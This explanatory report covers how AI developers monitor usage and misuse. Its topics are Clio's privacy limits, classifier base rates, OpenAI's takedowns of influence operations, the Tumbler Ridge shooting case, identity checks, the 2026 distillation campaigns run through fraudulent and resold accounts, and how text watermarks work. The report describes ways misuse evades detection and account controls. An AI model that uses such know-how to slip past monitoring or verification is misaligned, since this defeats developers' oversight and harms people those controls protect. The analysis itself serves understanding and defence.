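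Claude also tends to give clusters names that suggest harm. Under its instructions, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This suits a team looking for abuse, which would rather check a few innocent clusters than miss a harmful one, but it makes the names a poor basis for estimating how common abuse is.

Some of the pilot's most interesting findings depend on Claude's judgement in this way. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks, ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. How far to trust that figure depends on where Claude draws the line between consequential and trivial tasks. METR was better able to check Claude's judgement. It asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The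 two were correlated, which shows that Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but its estimates could still all be too high.

### What privacy costs in detail

The protections that keep people anonymous also remove information a developer might want. Clio drops a rare use from a research run if too few accounts share it. If Anthropic applied the same rule to API traffic, Clio would count the symptom checker's 100,000 users as one account because they all share one key. It would then discard any cluster that contained only their questions, even if the cluster contained thousands of questions.

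Lower minimums would show more, but they would also make it easier to identify people. Before it released the pilot's data, Anthropic gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive phrasing. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will make future studies safer and probably less detailed.

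Suppressing small groups doesn't always hide them. If a study of 100 conversations reports that 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, a reader can work out that the remaining user's frustration was high. Anthropic accepts this kind of leak unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

### What developers know and what they publish

Anthropic's staff can see more than outsiders can. In the 2026 pilot, they altered or removed up to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly to hide how users had bypassed Claude's safeguards. Anthropic passes aggregated data on such violations to its safety team as standard practice. In 2024 it was already running Clio on some direct API traffic for safety investigations, but it did not publish the results. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data,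 which gives every developer a reason not to publish it. OpenAI says it releases its Signals data with a delay and uses differential privacy techniques, so its economists presumably have more recent and more exact figures than the public.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose publicly. Wan and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), the researchers interpret the lower average as a real decline.

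Besides the rewritten questions, a change in the companies covered explains some of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Two of them had the lowest scores of all, so adding them lowered the average without any company becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, though a journal published it in 2026 with the same title and scores.

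Companies probably disclose so little about use and about impact for different reasons. A developer that charges by the token must know how many tokens it sells, so if it publishes no figure for its own API, it has chosen not to. The developer may not know the impact, though. Clio can show that thousands of people asked Claude about chest pain, but not how many of them went to hospital.

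## How do developers find misuse in their logs, and what do they miss?

Usage studies describe what most people do with a model. A developer trying to stop fraud, propaganda or violence has to find a few accounts among millions and decide what to do about them.

### From a flag to a ban

Developers usually start with classifiers, which score each message and flag those above a chosen threshold. At OpenAI, automated systems scan ChatGPT conversations in real time and send serious cases to human reviewers, as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). If the reviewers find a credible threat, the company may share account data with the police.

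When an account contains violent content, reviewers decide both whether it broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described this review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). Many accounts break the policies without giving reviewers a reason to contact the police.

Investigators also look for other accounts that the same people control. An account that looks like a minor nuisance may be one of hundreds. This was true of the spam network that Clio exposed and of the distillation campaigns of 2026, whose operators collected a model's outputs to train their own models. The developer then bans the accounts it has linked, though the people behind them may come back. OpenAI says that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with a few changes.

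Partly for that reason, developers share what they find with each other and with social media companies, which can see the posts that a chatbot's users publish. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after a lead from Meta. The accounts had been generating posts for both sides of political arguments in the United States.

Reports published by other developers also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits a detailed Anthropic report on an influence operation with enabling investigators to link the operation to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had shut down a year earlier. It also describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI's logs recorded that question, but they would not show any work the group then did with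 DeepSeek's model.

### About one flag in a hundred is right

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 10,100 flags a day, of which roughly 1 in 100 is correct.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When harmful conversations are this rare, a classifier with a tiny error rate on harmless conversations will flag far more of them than there are harmful ones. The table shows how the result changes with a better or a more cautious classifier.

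| Harmful conversations caught | Innocent conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 99 of 100 | 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.01% | About 1,000 | 7% |

Cutting the false alarms to a tenth makes each flag about nine times as likely to be correct, while catching the last harmful conversation barely changes the reviewers' workload. The simplest way to cut false alarms is to raise the classifier's threshold, but it then misses more harmful conversations, as in the bottom row. A developer might accept missing 30 spam conversations a day, but not 30 in which someone plans a shooting.

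Reviewing 10,100 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, so the developer would need 105 full-time reviewers to keep up. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and if they wrongly upheld 1% of the false alarms, the developer would act against about 100 innocent conversations a day, roughly as many as the harmful ones. A second classifier could reduce the number of flags before anyone read them, but it would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. For example, both might flag a novelist's murder scene as violent.

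Finding out what a classifier misses is even harder. The 99% in the example would come from a test on conversations that people had already labelled, but real traffic has no labels. If the classifier actually missed half of the harmful conversations, 50 of them would be among the nearly 10 million it had not flagged. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding any of them, so a developer could check its classifier diligently and still wrongly believe that it worked.

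Developers learn about many of the cases they miss from other companies, journalists, the police or victims. Their own threat reports don't show how many cases were missed, because they describe only those that investigators found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, covers romance scams and covert influence operations. In the two and a half years to October 2026, OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations, but there may have been 35 in all, or 300.

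### A Russian research centre in Latin America

The most elaborate of the 30 was a Russian operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on October 8, 2026, describes it and an Iranian operation. The Russian operators mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and sometimes tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

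The influence operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

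Investigators probably learned more from the internal reports than they would have from many fake posts. The reports covered wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI inferred from these details that the operators controlled the centre and were not just employees or observers. They ran it through an invented leader called Mia Clark, and the people they hired in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

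The logs revealed the centre's purpose, but much of its work took place outside ChatGPT. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that the centre had published. The local staff had written much of this material themselves, from their own research, so a classifier looking for propaganda in ChatGPT's outputs would have missed that part.

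Investigators also had to look outside the logs to learn whether the campaign had worked. In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators also said that schools had sent them photographs of the events, but their claim seems to be the only evidence of this.

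Other outside evidence came from people who tried to correct the falsehoods. In Ecuador, the news site Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. In Bolivia, the government had to deny a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that La Paz was about to lose its water. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far an influence campaign spreads, the highest rating it had yet given an operation it disrupted.

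The operators also took credit in their prompts for events they had nothing to do with, so the logs accurately recorded false claims. OpenAI warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

OpenAI also could not establish who employed the people behind Dark Clark. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence network, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for stunts that others had linked to Politology, such as a made-up story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. They may have worked for Politology, or they may have been taking credit for its work. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, but it did not establish whether those accounts were connected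 to Dark Clark.

The Iranian operators left more of their campaign in the logs. They used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines. OpenAI then found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest dated from July 2025, so the operation had been running for more than a year when OpenAI announced the bans. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

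The share of an operation that passes through one developer's model varies widely. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian accounts had been using ChatGPT to write comments promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts in Israel. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that many were copies of real academic work. The site also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. OpenAI could not have learned from chat logs that none of these experts had heard of the institute, a fact reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

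In other cases, developers can use their logs to connect separate pieces of public evidence. In February 2025, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said his team could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

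### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal later reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

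OpenAI's staff debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided against it. O'Leary wrote that, from what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. British Columbia, which has since sued OpenAI, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

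On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant, and finally herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at about 25.

OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the banned account only after the shooting. Once the police had named her, OpenAI discovered that she had kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, and it gave that account to the police too. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it apparently had not detected her.

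In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary set out a looser rule for referrals. The revised criteria allow for the possibility that someone about to commit violence never mentions the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under this rule if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

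The letter says that OpenAI began revising its criteria "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, from Global News, reports that OpenAI did not give the exact date when a Canadian broadcaster asked for it. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied a looser rule to accounts it had already banned. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone reviewed those accounts.

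| When | What OpenAI had on record | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Conversations about gun violence, and an automated flag | She had broken the rules but was not planning an imminent attack | Banned the account and did not tell the police |
| Between the ban and the shooting | Conversations on a second account | Did not realise that the account was hers | Left the account unconnected to the ban |
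| After police named her, February 2026 | Both accounts, and now her name | Both accounts were hers | Gave both to the police |
| February 26, 2026 | The same conversations from June 2025 | They would justify a referral under the new rule | Promised further changes |

OpenAI judged the June 2025 conversations differently in February 2026 because it had changed its criteria, and by then the attack was public knowledge. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. No one can know whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

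### Does knowing create a duty to act?

By September 2026 the victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit that month. The families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits and argues that another court would be a better place to hear them.

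In the US and Canada, people generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known American exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A therapist has a professional relationship with the patient and is trained to judge danger, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. However, OpenAI's reviewers had examined the account of the user in this case and discussed whether to call the police.

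Negligence also depends on whether a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have foreseen harm of this kind. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, though OpenAI can still say that violent scenarios in June did not make an attack in February foreseeable. Foreseeability usually isn't enough to prove aiding and abetting. The plaintiffs would normally have to show that OpenAI actually knew of the planned crime and gave substantial help.

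Both sides now use the records as evidence. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also said that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about a newer version, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. But the refusals could also help the plaintiffs, because each time the software treated a request as unacceptable. A refusal doesn't necessarily alert anyone, so the total doesn't show how much OpenAI's staff knew before the shooting.

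OpenAI tried to keep the conversations under seal. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of court filings that quote them, with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT. Even where the act applies, it allows but does not require a company to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life.

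Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. If the courts find that it had one because its staff had reviewed the account, developers will have a reason to review fewer accounts. A company that had never looked at Van Rootselaar's conversations could have used the Florida defence and said it knew nothing. It might also have deleted the conversations soon afterwards, leaving the plaintiffs much less to quote.

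US law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, but doesn't require the service to search for it. In theory, this gives companies an incentive not to look. OpenAI scans images for the material anyway, presumably because it doesn't want to host it and a scandal would cost more than the scanning. Deciding whether to report a violent conversation is harder, because reviewers have to guess what the person will do.

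So far there is little sign that developers are searching less for misuse. After the shooting, OpenAI promised more detection, and Anthropic now requires data retention for its strongest models. A court could also reduce the incentive not to search by asking whether the developer had a reasonable system for finding and handling threats, rather than only what its reviewers saw, because the developer would then have to defend a decision not to search.

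### The case against telling the police more

Canadian politicians wanted OpenAI to report more to the police. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that making companies report what people privately write to a chatbot would undermine privacy and encourage them to watch their users more closely. If the threshold for reporting were low, police could investigate innocent users. He also doubted that such a rule would stay limited to chatbots, because technology companies handle almost everything people write, including emails, text messages and stored documents.

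The base-rate problem supports him. Suppose a developer rightly bans 1,000 people for violent conversations, and one of them would go on to attack someone. If the developer reported them all, the police would also receive reports about 999 people who would not. Some of those 999 would be in distress and might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to get help.

An argument for reporting more users to the police is that eight people died, and that a needless police visit does far less harm than a missed attack. The police may also be able to sort the reports better than the company can, because they can check for earlier calls to the same address or for registered guns. This argument is strongest when there are few reports and officers are likely to be calm and helpful. It is weaker for people who have good reason to fear the police, and for users in countries where the government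 treats criticism as a threat.

Geist thinks companies should have to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of what they disclose to governments and the police. If the standards proved too strict, the government could help write common ones. He would judge OpenAI by whether its process was sound and whether the company followed it. Publishing the standards would make it much easier to tell a bad rule from a bad decision, which outsiders could not do in February 2026 without summoning executives to Ottawa. But publishing the old rule would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because OpenAI seems to have applied its threshold as written, which required signs of an imminent attack.

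Arrangements such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing leave the text with the customer. If an employee of that customer described a shooting, the employer would have the text and the employee's name, but might have nobody on staff with experience judging threats.

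## How much does checking customers' identity add?

If OpenAI had checked Jesse Van Rootselaar's passport for both of her accounts, it might have recognised her when she opened the second. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who a customer is before or while they use a service. AI developers now run such checks, but only on some customers, and the checks differ a lot in what they establish.

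### Four kinds of check

Suppose the firm that makes the triage tool opens an account with a developer. The developer's cheapest option is to text a code to the founder's phone or put a small charge on her card. Passing this check shows that someone can read messages sent to that number or spend money on that card. The check makes it more expensive to open a thousand false accounts, but a thief can pass it with a stolen card, and anyone can rent a phone number for a few minutes.

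The developer could ask for her passport and a live selfie instead. If the document is genuine and the face matches, the developer knows there is a real person behind the account and can recognise her if she comes back after a ban, but it still doesn't know whether she makes medical software.

The developer confirms that a business exists by comparing its name, address and registration number with official records. A shell company registered last month would pass this check, so ownership matters too. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have genuine papers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes ownership in the details it tells businesses to have ready, though OpenAI says its review may include "compliance or risk screening", which could cover ownership.

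Finally, the developer can ask what the firm wants the model for and demand evidence. This is the only check that deals directly with purpose. It shows that the firm had a believable reason when it applied, but the developer needs its own logs to find out whether the firm kept to that purpose.

### Who has to show a document

OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API for identity documents in April 2025. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, OpenAI blamed "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules. At first each document could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could have verified about four a year. OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*. The之 same document also describes a separate business check, which may involve tax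 records and proof that the applicant can act for the company.

Anthropic followed in April 2026, when it said it would verify some new accounts through Persona, an identity-checking company. Both developers require an original, physical government document, and neither accepts a scan or a digital driving licence. A business that Anthropic verifies must supply its registration details and the applicant's ID.

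Most users are probably never asked to verify their identity. OpenAI asks for verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models, and a customer who fails can keep using whatever was already available. Advertisers need only the business check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities and routine checks on the integrity of its platform. A fraudster who needs only an ordinary model to write phishing emails may therefore never have to show identification.

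### Vetted access to hacking tools

A request for help breaking into a bank's network looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from a tester the bank has hired. Developers therefore relax the safeguards on some of their most capable models for people who can show they do security work. Anthropic started in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it announced plans to widen vetted access. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

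| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

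The evidence requirements get stricter with each tier. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no industry accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Faking this evidence would take a fraudster far longer than renting a phone number. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

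Vetting also gives Anthropic information that an intermediary would otherwise keep. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud host must open an Anthropic account and link their cloud account to it. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, they must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Everyone in the programme must accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption, so Anthropic can usually compare what customers do with what they said they would do.

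By default, members can use this access only for their own organisation's security work or for independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate approval to use it for clients, who may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also considers applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can type their own prompts, presumably because it would have vetted the product's maker but not those customers.

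OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI checks individual applicants' government ID, runs further identity checks and looks at signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret that stays on a physical device such as a USB key. Those who refuse keep only standard access to ChatGPT.

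The rule for organisations is less clear. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) allowed them to declare that their own login system resisted phishing. But Yubico (2026), which supplies the keys, described the September requirement as covering all members.

The keys address a criticism of OpenAI's original check. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner had called it a "baby step", partly because criminals can take over an account after its owner has passed the check. The keys make this harder because a remote thief can't easily copy a secret that never leaves a USB key. But a member can still lend the key to someone else or type in a friend's request.

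### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
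| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

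MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic caught it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

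Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It described its evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

The public replies seem to have come mostly from China's government. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done so and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After US intelligence agencies made a broader accusation in September, China's foreign ministry replied that the country's AI came from technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The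 Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Even if distillation is as normal as the ministry says, opening accounts under false pretences to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers would still break Anthropic's terms. Some people in the West responded with mockery, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI defend collecting other people's work as fair use. That may weaken Anthropic's moral position, but it isn't evidence about who ran the accounts.

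The campaigns show that a developer can see what an account does without knowing who controls it. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. Anthropic had a record of every exchange, but the sign-up details were false. It identified the companies, and even individual researchers, from the traffic.

A document check with a limit of one account per person would have made this harder, because the operators would have needed 24,000 people willing to show their passports. They could have used fewer accounts, but 100 accounts would have had to send 160,000 exchanges each, which would have been much easier to notice. So a check can make the logs more useful even when the person who passes it is acting for someone else.

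But careless vetting can make things worse. Anthropic found that the false accounts most often came through its routes for education, security research and startups, which give customers something extra for claiming to be students, researchers or founders. It has since tightened verification for all three.

### Resold accounts and credits

The three companies reached Claude through services that resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another. Some of the accounts were on Anthropic's API and others were on cloud platforms, where the host knows the customer's details.

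Okta, which sells login and identity software, studied this market in July 2026 and found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscription prices. Sellers can afford these discounts because they collect free trials, new-customer credits and startup grants, often with false registrations. Their buyers include people in China who can't buy access directly, people looking for a bargain and people who want to stay anonymous. Many sellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information. Two of the services had left their user counts publicly visible, and each had fewer than 1,000 users.

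The reseller forwards each buyer's request through one of the accounts in its pool, so the developer may see several buyers' requests under one account, or one buyer's requests spread across several accounts.

A reseller can read all the prompts and may sell them. Some resellers also secretly substitute a cheaper model, so when a person complains about a bad answer from Claude, the answer may have come from a different model.

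A developer can know a customer's real identity without knowing who is using the model. A person can pass every check and then sell the account, and a thief can copy a verified company's API key. An honest application maker also hides its users from the developer when it serves them all through one key, as in the symptom checker example.

Okta recommends that developers require passkeys at sign-up and stop issuing API keys that never expire, because anyone can copy such a key into a file and sell it. Okta sells tools for both, but it also reports that it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Anthropic is also restricting API keys for its vetted customers. Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will allow no API keys at all, so customers will have to use short-lived credentials.

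### What US law requires of cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal relied on executive orders from Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The rule would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. An industry group, i2Coalition (2024), objected that the proposal did not sensibly define which services it covered and gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would involve.

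The proposal seems never to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not finalised, based on a text from March 2025. A US Congress bill (2026), dated January 11, would order the department to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which would make little sense if it already did. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still called for such a regime after the House of Representatives had passed a related bill that month.

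That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to advanced chips, but it leaves the details to later regulations. It was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

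On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department brought in a rule on data centres that rent out advanced chips, without waiting for Congress. From 2009 until then, the US had generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

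The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership, which developers' own verification pages don't mention.

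Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could change.

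The rule covers people who rent computing power, not people who buy answers from a hosted model, so it would probably not have stopped the distillation campaigns. Even when a data centre identifies a customer, the developer of the model they run may not learn the customer's identity.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen documents

A passport check can link an account's conversations, which may be about an illness or a divorce, to a named person. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them. This arrangement protects users better against curious employees than against court orders, because Anthropic will hand over verification data in response to a valid legal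 demand.

Identity checks also shut some people out. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list, and it won't manually override a failed result or explain it in detail. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that hardware keys cost money to manage and replace, may be unavailable in some countries, and may be difficult for people with limited dexterity or vision to use. It suggests passkeys stored in software as a more convenient alternative.

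OpenAI accepts any compatible key, and on September 1 Yubico extended its offer for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. OpenAI can also point out that people who fail a check keep the access they already had. That access is enough for someone who wants help with an essay, but it leaves a hospital's security researcher in an unsupported country with weaker tools against the same attackers everyone else faces.

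Thieves may also want the stored documents, and a person whose passport photo leaks can't change her face the way she could change a password. Anthropic says that the data is encrypted and that contracts limit what Persona can do with it. Since Persona keeps the documents and Anthropic keeps the chats, a thief who broke into one company would not automatically get both. But OpenAI also uses Persona for Trusted Access for Cyber, so a single break-in at Persona could expose customers of both developers, including security researchers with access to powerful hacking tools.

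A developer could reduce this risk by having the images deleted as soon as the check is over. It would then have less evidence for reviewing appeals, and it would need another way to recognise a banned user who returned, such as a scrambled code made from the passport number.

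## Can a text or image be traced back to the model that made it?

Logs and identity checks start from an account, but sometimes a developer has only an item, such as an anonymous article or a picture on X, and wants to know whether its model made it. The developer can look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern it placed in the model's outputs so that a detector could recognise them. It can also read signed information attached to a file, or compare the item with outputs it has stored.

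### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the sampler, then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that changes the scores just before the sampler picks.

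Suppose a model writing a letter to a patient has just produced the token "chest". A program uses that token and a secret key to split the vocabulary, apparently at random, into favoured and disfavoured tokens. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every favoured token, and the sampler picks the next token as usual. The program then makes a new split for the following position. Anyone with the key can repeat each split later, because it depends only on the key and the previous token.

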